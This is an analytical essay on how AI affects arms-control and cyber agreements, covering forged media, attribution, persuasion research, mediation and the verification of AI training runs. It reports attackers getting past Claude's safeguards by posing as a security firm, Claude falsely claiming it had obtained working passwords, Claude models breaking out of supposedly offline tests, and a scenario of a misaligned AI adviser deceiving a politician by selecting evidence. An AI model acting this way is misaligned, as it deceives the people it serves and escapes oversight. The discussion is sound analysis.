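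Digital signatures would defeat some of the tricks used in the Iran war. DW found an account that posed as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-image company, and put the company's logo on fake pictures of burning oil facilities. The impostor could copy the logo, but could not have produced MizarVision's signature without the company's key.

But a valid signature proves only that the holder of a key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene may have been staged, the camera may have been pointed at a screen, or the signer may be lying. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how Netanyahu's official account posted real footage of him with AI-generated speech in Farsi, a language he does not speak. A signature from his office would have been valid even though he never spoke the words.

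The devices can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found that a multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture the camera had not taken. A missing signature is weak evidence of fabrication, because most cameras do not sign their pictures and many websites remove signatures. If people came to distrust all unsigned evidence, a government could more easily dismiss what a witness recorded on an ordinary phone.

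Watermarks can identify content made with AI. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the output of Google's AI tools, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that it helped fact-checkers expose the radar picture. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* notes that such a watermark cannot show whether AI made the whole image or only edited it. A forger can also use a generator that adds no watermark.

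People can check whether an event took place by comparing independent sources. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps by pasting copied patches of forest over it. Images from other providers showed the buildings. To hide a site from every provider, someone would have to deceive several companies or build a physical cover.

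Suppose three independent sensors each catch a violation with probability p = 0.7 and raise a false alarm with probability f = 0.1. If monitors act only when at least two sensors agree, p rises to about 0.78 and f falls to about 0.03. Requiring agreement helps much less when the sources are poor. With three sources that each have a p of 0.3 and an f of 0.2, the gap between p and f would widen only from 0.10 to about 0.11. The calculation fails if the sources share a weakness, such as reliance on the same company's images or the same army's footage.

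In American federal courts, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, a standard that a good forgery can easily meet. In 2025 the committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence held in reserve a draft rule aimed at deepfakes. A party alleging fabrication would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that the item is fake. The other side would then have to show that it is more likely genuine than not. The first requirement stops litigants from casting doubt on real evidence just by calling it a deepfake, and the second protects litigants who are framed with fake evidence. The committee also published a draft rule on the reliability of openly machine-generated evidence, such as a software analysis, which is a different problem from forgery.

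An arms control commission could adopt the same two steps. They would work less well there, because no judge can compel a government to hand over its original files, and a commission whose members must all agree may never reach a finding.

### Are treaty monitors less exposed than the public?

Treaty monitors can often choose their instruments in advance, whereas the public has to judge whatever appears online. Designers of a nuclear test ban faced the risk of forged evidence decades before generative AI. They wanted to bury seismometers in a rival's territory to detect underground explosions, but the host controlled the surrounding land and the cables, and could have replaced the data with a recording from a day without explosions. Encrypting the data would have prevented this, but the host could not have checked what else the instrument was sending.

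The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons and others at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on a solution in which the instrument signs its data without hiding them. A sealed unit holds the key and is built to reveal tampering. The host can read every message but cannot forge one, so p stays high without much increase in D. However, the monitoring state built the unit and might know its key, so it could still fabricate data showing an explosion. If each side installs its own signing device, nobody can forge an accepted record without both keys, which protects the host from being framed.

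Such arrangements do not depend on anyone spotting a fake by eye. Inspectors can also compare a reading with the host's declarations, visit the site, and take weeks over a judgement that a social media user makes in seconds. On this evidence, synthetic media should raise f and lower p far less for a seismic network or a sealed IAEA camera than for public opinion. A host could still stage the scene in front of the camera, as it could before AI.

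The protection covers only what the instruments measure. Suspicion about an undeclared site often begins with a defector's account, a leaked document or a commercial satellite image, any of which can be fabricated. An inspection can clear an innocent state, but the state has to reveal sensitive information in the process, and a rival could force it to do so repeatedly by forging more tips. If the accused state refuses access because it has been framed before, others may take its refusal as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq.

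Governments, rather than monitors, decide on the punishment, and they answer to publics and allies who may see the forged video before the inspectors' report. In 2003 the IAEA's experts exposed the Niger letters as forgeries but could not control what governments did next. Good instruments therefore protect p and f better than they protect L.

Ceasefires are the hardest case, since much of the evidence comes from soldiers' phones and the parties' own drones. From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored the front line in eastern Ukraine with its own patrols, cameras and drones. A new mission could add digitally signed footage and require readings from its sensors to match, but only where both armies let it install and use the equipment.

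## Do cyber attacks that are hard to trace undermine promises of restraint?

A government's promise not to hack a rival's power grid is hard to check. If the grid goes down, engineers may discover that someone attacked it but not who did. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act, to a standard that others accept. Without attribution, the victim cannot penalise the right party, so a government that breaks its promise has little to lose.

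In the small model, p is then the chance that the victim notices an attack multiplied by the chance that it can trace the attack to the culprit. If it notices 80% of attacks and traces half of these, p is 0.4 and the deal holds with the earlier numbers. If it still notices 80% but traces only a third of them, p falls to about 0.27 and cheating becomes the better choice. Each attack that investigators wrongly blame on an innocent party also raises f.

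Because cyber weapons are in the dead zone, promises of restraint tend to limit how states use them, and the parties have to judge compliance from attacks that have already happened.

### What it takes to name an attacker

Investigators may trace an attack to certain computers without learning who was using them. A government may be privately sure who was responsible and still fail to convince anyone else. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) treat attribution as a matter of degree. It involves technical work on how the intruder got in, operational work on what kind of campaign it was, and a strategic judgement about who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows between the technical work and the strategic judgement, because investigators can rarely infer a motive from malicious code.

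Many technical clues are traces of human habits. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's servers went quiet at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. In another case, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to link a hacker's nickname, "cpyy", to a named man. The researcher then traced pictures from a folder called "office" in the man's online photo album to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Attackers can easily fake working hours or the language settings in their code, so investigators look for several clues that agree.

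Private confidence about who carried out an attack often depends on evidence from outside the hacked network. In 1998 American officials discovered a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies, which they named Moonlight Maze. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images for signs that suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. This evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which few companies could have done.

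The evidence that convinces a government may be too sensitive to publish because it could expose an informant or an intercepted line. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's activities in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, but Panetta offered no proof. The 2014 indictment contained few forensic details, but it named the officers, their victims and the dates of thefts, and Rid and Buchanan think it made the American case more credible.

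In the small model, this gap affects L. A victim that is sure of the culprit can retaliate alone, but allies who doubt the accusation will not join in sanctions. Publicity alone has a modest effect. After the security firm Mandiant exposed the same officers' unit in February 2013, its hacking stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the exposure.

### The 2015 pledge between the United States and China

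On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The ban applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015), so it did not cover ordinary spying for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, officials were to meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. The two governments did not set up inspections or a body to rule on violations.

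In the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He said he could impose sanctions on hackers where there was proof. But Xi had warned him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. An attack from Chinese soil would therefore not be enough to show that China had broken its word.

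The number of known break-ins did fall. The American security firm FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, followed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. Lawfare read the report's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from autumn 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China seemed to be keeping the pledge.

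However, the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, added that the hackers might have learned to evade FireEye or become choosier about targets, or the targets might have improved their defences. A drop in detected attacks could therefore reflect either restraint or better concealment.

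The thieves' purpose was also hard to establish. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge. In one intrusion that lasted until March 2016, a group gathered data on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software is useful to both armies and businesses, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not be sure of the purpose without seeing how the thieves used the data. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security firm with hacking several companies, including the satellite-navigation developer Trimble. The prosecutors alleged a commercial motive but did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

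American officials differed on whether China was keeping the 2015 agreement on espionage. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative's office declared that China had violated it, but in July the State Department was still "monitoring" compliance (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal, but that attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made. Beijing replied that the accusation had no factual basis. The American think tank CFR later argued that China had always meant to continue and had only wanted to stop getting caught.

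Better forensics would have settled only part of this dispute, because the pledge depended on what a government knew and intended, which an intruder's code seldom reveals. A promise to stay out of hospital networks or power stations would be easier to judge, because the break-in itself would be the violation. The case is also some evidence that imperfect attribution can restrain a state if the penalties are believable. The decline began at about the time of the first indictments, although Xi's military reforms make it hard to tell how much the indictments mattered.

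### How AI changes the search for culprits

AI can remove some of the human traces that investigators use. An AI agent does not need to keep human working hours, and it can write in whatever language its operator chooses. If it writes new code for each target, investigators will also find fewer reused tools that link one attack to another. This could hurt public attribution in particular, because Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence came from attackers' mistakes or their failure to consider what investigators might find.

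AI may also lengthen the list of suspects. Few governments could have built Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, because it was so complex and so hard to test without similar centrifuges. If AI supplies the programming skill, investigators can rule out fewer suspects, although equipment and inside knowledge will remain scarce.

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues still listed as an open question how far AI would lower the resources needed for cyber attacks. By November, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, was saying that AI made it "way easier" to launch attacks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), which quotes him, also describes a Google report on hackers who use increasingly sophisticated AI techniques to devise and carry out attacks.

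Having many attackers is also a problem for honest states. Suppose investigators wrongly blame an honest state for 5% of the attacks that others carry out. With two such attacks during the agreement, f is about 0.1. With ten, f is about 0.4, so the honest state would expect 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 from joining and would stay out.

The best-known AI-run campaign illustrates these changes. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage operation in which attackers used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second, with people stepping in at only a handful of decision points in each attack. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending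 to work for a legitimate security firm. Claude also made errors, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Anthropic stated with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. It had watched the attackers' activity on its own service, which the victims could not see. But it did not publish the technical indicators that outside experts would have needed to check the claim, and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. Anthropic may well have been right, but the public had to rely on the word of one company, which was also selling AI for cyber defence.

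The denial matched Beijing's general position that it takes no part in overseas cyber espionage. China now makes its own accusations, including one in 2025 that named alleged NSA agents, according to Fidelity's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. Neither government is likely to accept the other's evidence, so more accusations may not bring them closer to agreeing on who did what.

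The Anthropic case also supports the argument that AI makes attacks easier to trace. An attacker who rents a model from a company leaves that company with a record of the operation, which investigators of earlier attacks did not have. Defenders can use AI to search more network records, analyse malicious code faster and compare an intrusion with thousands of earlier ones. A single revealing mistake may be enough for an investigator to identify the attacker. Attackers can get around some of these advantages, though. A state that runs an openly available model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company, and AI that recognises a group's habits can also help another group to imitate them.

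Attackers benefit from speed, at least at first. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation. AI also gives victims less time before the damage is done. A government that must respond within hours will have weaker evidence than one that can wait for months. Late attribution can still deter attackers from breaking a promise of restraint, provided that the victim remains willing to impose the penalty once it knows who was responsible.

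AI will probably weaken public proof of who carried out an attack more than it weakens the best intelligence agencies' private confidence. People still have to order and pay for a state's operations, and spies or intercepted messages can expose those people whatever software does the hacking. But these are the sources governments least want to reveal. If this is right, major powers may still be able to deter each other directly, while smaller states and companies will depend more on accusations they cannot check. This judgement is tentative because governments keep much of their work on attribution secret.

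### When an accident looks like an attack

Before anyone can identify an attacker, they must establish that there was an attack. In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States and elsewhere made this difficult for the public. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on November 16. The next day, Apple and Marriott had problems and a classified NSA network went offline.

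The American government said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that hackers had caused them, and the companies gave similar answers. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan a software bug, and Apple an internal update. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that conspiracy theories still spread on social media, and Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages set off panic buying.

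The variety of causes makes coincidence believable. But outsiders could not inspect the systems, and both a company and a government may have reasons to hide a successful attack. Even the official accounts of the NSA failure differed in emphasis, though they are compatible. The agency said its network had gone down during routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the failure to urgent repairs after the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. AI had helped find those flaws, so on Clayton's account it contributed to the failure through defensive work.

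In the same month, on November 24, an unnamed source told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. It was not clear who was responsible. Officials could therefore be right that the outages were accidents even if an attack was under way elsewhere.

Suppose the United States and a rival had promised not to attack each other's civilian networks. An accidental failure during a crisis could lead one side to accuse the other falsely, which raises f, while a real attack could pass for a software bug, which lowers p. The amount of damage would be a poor guide to intent, since, as Rid and Buchanan point out, a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger or an unintended result of spying. The two sides could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance to share technical records of major failures and to wait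 for a joint review before they respond, though each would have to accept some loss of secrecy.

### Attacks on the monitoring itself

A cheating party could also attack the instruments that are supposed to catch it. Similarly, one version of Stuxnet recorded normal readings from equipment in the Iranian plant and played them back to the operators while it interfered with the centrifuges. A digital signature offers no protection if the attacker changes the reading before the instrument signs it. Attackers can also alter the times in a computer's activity logs, which may hide an intrusion or make it look like someone else's.

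The signing keys aren't always safe either. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates in the name of Google and others. According to Rid and Buchanan, these allowed him to intercept the email of as many as 300,000 Iranians. An intruder with similar access to the keys used to verify a treaty could forge proof of compliance or of a rival's violation.

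The same problem can arise in computer chips themselves. If an agreement relied on chips to report how much computing they had done, a hidden flaw in their design or built-in software could make every report too low. The owner of the data centre would have a motive to exploit such a flaw and plenty of time alone with the hardware.

Such an attack can be worse than having poor monitors, because the victims do not know that p has fallen and keep complying while the other side arms. Extra sensors may not help either. The earlier two-out-of-three rule caught about 78% of violations. If there is a one-in-three chance that the monitored state secretly controls all three sensors, the rule catches about 52%, less than the 70% caught by a single sensor that the state cannot control.

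Designers can use equipment from different makers, keep some instruments offline, and give each side its own copy of every record as it is made. Inspectors can compare the digital record with something physical, such as a plant's electricity use. A rival could still hack the monitoring system and use it to spy. This risk raises D, so a state may refuse to connect the system to its most sensitive sites.

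### Could faster repairs make cheating less worthwhile?

AI also helps defenders find and repair software flaws, which could lower g. A government that breaks its promise needs a way into its rival's systems, and a repair may close that route before the attack achieves much. If g falls from 2 to 1 in the small model, the government complies when p is at least 0.2, instead of 0.3. A victim that notices 80% of attacks would then need to trace only 25% of those, down from 37.5%. Cyber promises could therefore become easier to keep even if attribution got somewhat worse.

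The evidence so far is mixed. AI has helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP and in Java, another widely used language, and the discoveries led to urgent repairs. But attackers can also learn from a repair where the flaw was. Google found that hackers were using AI to work backwards from security updates to the weaknesses they fix, and Cappos, quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, says AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Organisations that install updates late may be worse off than before, while the NSA's experience suggests that those that rush to install them may break their own systems. Whether AI ends up helping attackers or defenders more will depend partly on who gets the strongest models first.

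During the transition, a state with a secret stock of software flaws may expect its rival's AI to find and fix them within months. It would then have a reason to attack before they were fixed, like a declining power in Powell's account of war. Making repairs gradually, or on both sides at once, would weaken that incentive, but defenders who know of a dangerous flaw can seldom safely delay fixing it.

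## Does AI persuasion make agreements harder to keep?

Even when everyone knows who broke an agreement, people have to decide whether to punish the violation. AI persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or support, could make them less willing to do so. It could also stop them from joining an agreement.

A persuader could target the negotiators, changing what they believe about the detection rate p and the benefit b without changing the real values. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to a party if the other side complies and −2 if the other side cheats. With the earlier numbers (f = 0.1, L = 10 and D = 1), an honest party joins only if it expects a benefit of at least 2, so it must believe the other side is at least two-thirds likely to comply. A negotiator who starts out believing that the chance of compliance is 80% would walk away if persuaded it was only 60%.

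A persuader could also turn the public against ratification. A leader who expects to lose votes over a treaty gains less from it, which lowers the leader's own b. If voters or a legislature must approve the treaty, they can block it even if the leader supports it.

Finally, a persuader could convince voters to forgive a leader who breaks a deal. L includes the penalty leaders face at home for breaking their word, which political scientists call an audience cost. If audience costs make up half of the small model's L of 10, persuasion would have to remove two thirds of them to push L below 6.7, where cheating becomes worthwhile.

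### How far can AI change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after discussing one with an AI model instructed to persuade them. The experiments used 19 models and 707 issues, including some on foreign policy and defence. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

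The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

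AI also persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching narrowed the gap, which disappeared only when the AI had to write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

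These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A campaign just before a ratification vote could therefore matter more than one meant to wear down support for a treaty over many years. A change of opinion also may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that the models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to act, for instance by signing a petition.

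All these participants had agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a normal chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on the policy, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. A treaty with 52% support in a referendum would still pass after a 1-point shift against it, but not after a 21-point shift.

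Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. Those who did changed their minds only slightly. The stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company could probably do better, though pushing harder would also make the effort easier to notice.

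None of these experiments tested trained diplomats, or leaders with their own advisers and intelligence reports. Most of the issues were domestic, and participants had little at stake. Knowledge may offer some protection. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This difference is small and does not show how an official would respond when defending a government's position.

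### Would voters still punish a broken promise?

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) used audience costs to explain how leaders make threats believable. In his model, these costs rise as a public confrontation goes on, so a leader who keeps escalating is probably serious.

The same reasoning could apply to promises of restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They cite a survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make such assurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Where voters would forgive the leader anyway, AI persuasion would do little to make the promise less credible.

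The other side must also believe that voters will punish the leader. The political scientist Matthew Baum and a co-author argue that this requires a free press, because the public otherwise cannot reliably learn whether a policy has failed. A leader who controls the media gains freedom at home but finds it harder to convince foreign governments that a commitment is binding. Slantchev likewise links audience costs to institutions that protect the media from political manipulation.

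Control over persuasive AI could create the same problem. If a government controlled the chatbots that most of its citizens use, a rival might expect the government to use them to persuade the public to accept a broken promise. The rival would then treat L as small from the start, even if the government never used the chatbots this way. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that quiet persuasion would achieve little, but the rival would act on its fears even if they were mistaken. Independent audits could help, since any view a chatbot secretly pushes has to show up in its answers, which auditors can check.

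AI might make a treaty easier to break by convincing voters that signing it was a mistake, without having to defend breaking promises. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) distinguishes the penalty for backing down after a threat from the penalty for threatening force in the first place. Voters could likewise judge leaders both for breaking a promise and for having made it, so voters who thought the treaty was a mistake might see breaking it as good sense.

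Persuasion can also increase audience costs. According to *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations*, the audience for an obscure issue is mainly interest groups and people who follow politics closely, and the general public joins as the issue becomes more prominent. A campaign that publicises a violation could therefore raise L.

It is hard to know how much of L is at risk because researchers have struggled to measure audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, explain that if the costs were large, leaders would foresee them and never back down, so nobody would observe the costs. Scholars also disagree about the historical record. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, defended the theory against Marc Trachtenberg's critique, while Reiter's finding that governments seldom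 tie their hands suggests that leaders avoid such costs where they can.

On present evidence, persuasion alone would rarely break a deal that has some margin. Suppose half of all voters would punish a leader for cheating, and a conversation with AI cut that to 40%, roughly the average effect in the 2025 experiments. If audience costs fell in proportion, from 5 to 4, L would fall from 10 to 9. That could still break a deal that was already close to failing.

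### Can AI help people agree?

Supporters of a treaty can use persuasive AI as well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. A government could use such conversations to win support for a good agreement. Opponents could use them to turn people against it, and the two campaigns might largely cancel out.

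If AI persuasion makes agreements harder to keep, the companies that supply the AI could influence whether agreements are kept by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In the experiment behind *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading chatbots carried out the assigned persuasion in every conversation, but the only topics were immigration and the minimum wage.

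AI can also look for terms that several people will accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would support them. The participants then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

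*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a trial of AI mediation with 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority of participants, more than 56%, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterward and that the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

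Later work has been less encouraging about whether people want such help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also covers a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not test the quality of the AI's work, so this reluctance is not evidence that AI runs discussions badly.

Rival governments have more reason to mislead a mediator than British volunteers do. Forethought proposes a neutral AI system that would hear each side's private position and suggest a deal, but warns that a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, both states would prefer peace if the first received between 0.5 and 0.7. A mediator that knew this might propose 0.6. If the first state falsely insisted on at least 0.6, the mediator would propose 0.65. But if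 the second state also lied and said it would give up no more than 0.55, the mediator would find no deal.

A good mediator could still reduce the number of bargains that fail because each side hides what it would accept, but it would do less to solve the commitment problem.

### Do honest assurances lose their value?

If anyone can use AI to sound convincing, listeners may stop believing honest people too. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or deceitful. An honest rival gives a convincing assurance 90% of the time, and a deceitful one 30% of the time. After hearing a convincing assurance, the government should put the chance that its rival is honest at 75%. If AI raises the deceitful rival's rate to 90%, a convincing assurance is no longer evidence of honesty, and the chance stays at 50%.

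This is a loss only where talk was informative to begin with. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as weak evidence, but they think officials who consistently stress the same aims over a long period provide some evidence of what a government wants. AI could weaken that evidence by making a consistent story easier to build and maintain. It would do less to costly signals, because persuasive words cannot substitute for destroying missiles in front of inspectors. Honest governments might then have to rely on such signals more often, and so give up more to reassure others.

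Some evidence suggests that people can become more careful without becoming suspicious of everything. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48%, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally.

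However, every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results do not show whether people would also discount balanced advice. If warnings halve the effect of good and bad arguments alike, they protect people from manipulation but also make it harder to win support for a sound treaty. Orchinik and Rand also did not measure trust in a foreign government's word, which is different from trust in AI.

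### Could AI advisers filter out manipulation?

Each party could ask its own AI to check what the other side tells it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI could change society, made a broader case for trusted AI advisers. He expects AI to become good at questions that people now settle by judgement, such as what other states intend and which deals are possible. Public advice from a trusted system could also protect a leader who makes an unpopular but sensible decision, while a leader who ignored it would look worse if things went wrong. By the same logic, a leader who broke a good agreement against such advice could face a higher audience cost.

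Shulman's case depends on users being able to tell that the advice is honest. If ChatGPT recommended regulations that favoured its maker, OpenAI, a government would have reason to doubt the advice. He hopes AI can be more transparent than human advisers, so that several parties could verify how a system works. It would also be reassuring if systems built by political opponents gave the same advice. But he thinks society may need to work hard on ways to test AI advice, so that trustworthy systems gain influence faster than manipulative ones.

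The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who has good reason to trust an AI adviser because it is nearly always right. The AI can then mislead the politician by selecting the evidence and offering only weak counterarguments. Staff memos and think-tank reports that seem to confirm its view come from the same AI. The scenario is speculative and assumes a powerful AI with harmful aims, but it shows a weakness in relying on past accuracy, since an adviser could be honest on routine questions and deceptive on an important one.

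A second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each adviser misses 30% of misleading arguments and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of them. Two copies of one company's model would make nearly the same errors, so the second would add little.

Access to AI advisers may also be unequal. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Smaller countries may have to rent an adviser from a company based in the country they are negotiating with. They would then worry that the adviser might favour that country or report their questions to it. If they went without an adviser, their opponents would be better prepared and better able to see through the other side's arguments.

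Slower negotiations could reduce this disadvantage. AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write at their length and speed, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness comes from making more claims than people can absorb. Negotiators could limit the length of written submissions and give each side time to check them with its own experts.

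## Can AI help rivals verify each other's compliance?

After rivals negotiate an agreement, each still has to find out whether the other is keeping it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example in which the United States and China promise to declare every AI training run above an agreed size. A training run is the computing job that produces an AI model.

Checking such a promise takes several steps. A laboratory declares a run. Monitors observe the chips it uses, compare what they see with the declaration, and challenge the laboratory if the two do not match. A joint body judges whether the mismatch is a violation, and the other government responds.

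AI helps most with observation and comparison, but the detection rate p also depends on challenge and judgement. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, p is about 0.41. Perfect observation would raise it only to 0.51. If the accused government has powerful friends, so that others dare to challenge it only half the time, p falls to about 0.26, and the government gains by cheating under the small model's earlier numbers.

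The response determines L and has to come in time. Daley points out that discovering a training run no longer provides a warning once the laboratory has trained and copied the forbidden model.

### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than figures from technical experts. Every visit was also an opportunity for spying. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

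Seismology alone could not have settled the number of inspections, because the right number also depends on how much a rival would gain by cheating and lose if caught. Officials can disagree about that gain and loss. Suppose the instruments left 30 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would find the test 10% of the time, and seven about 23%. If L is 10 and there are no false alarms, seven visits would deter a government that gains 2 from the test, but three would not. If the test were worth only 1, three visits would be enough.

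Each camp could also choose which technical assumptions to stress. For example, a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban could assume conditions that made this kind of cheating easier, while supporters could stress how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a secret AI training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon.

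### What AI adds

AI can search satellite images for suspicious sites, but it can only find what is visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. It missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have unusual cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 chips has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

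AI can also read far more records than human inspectors could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic.

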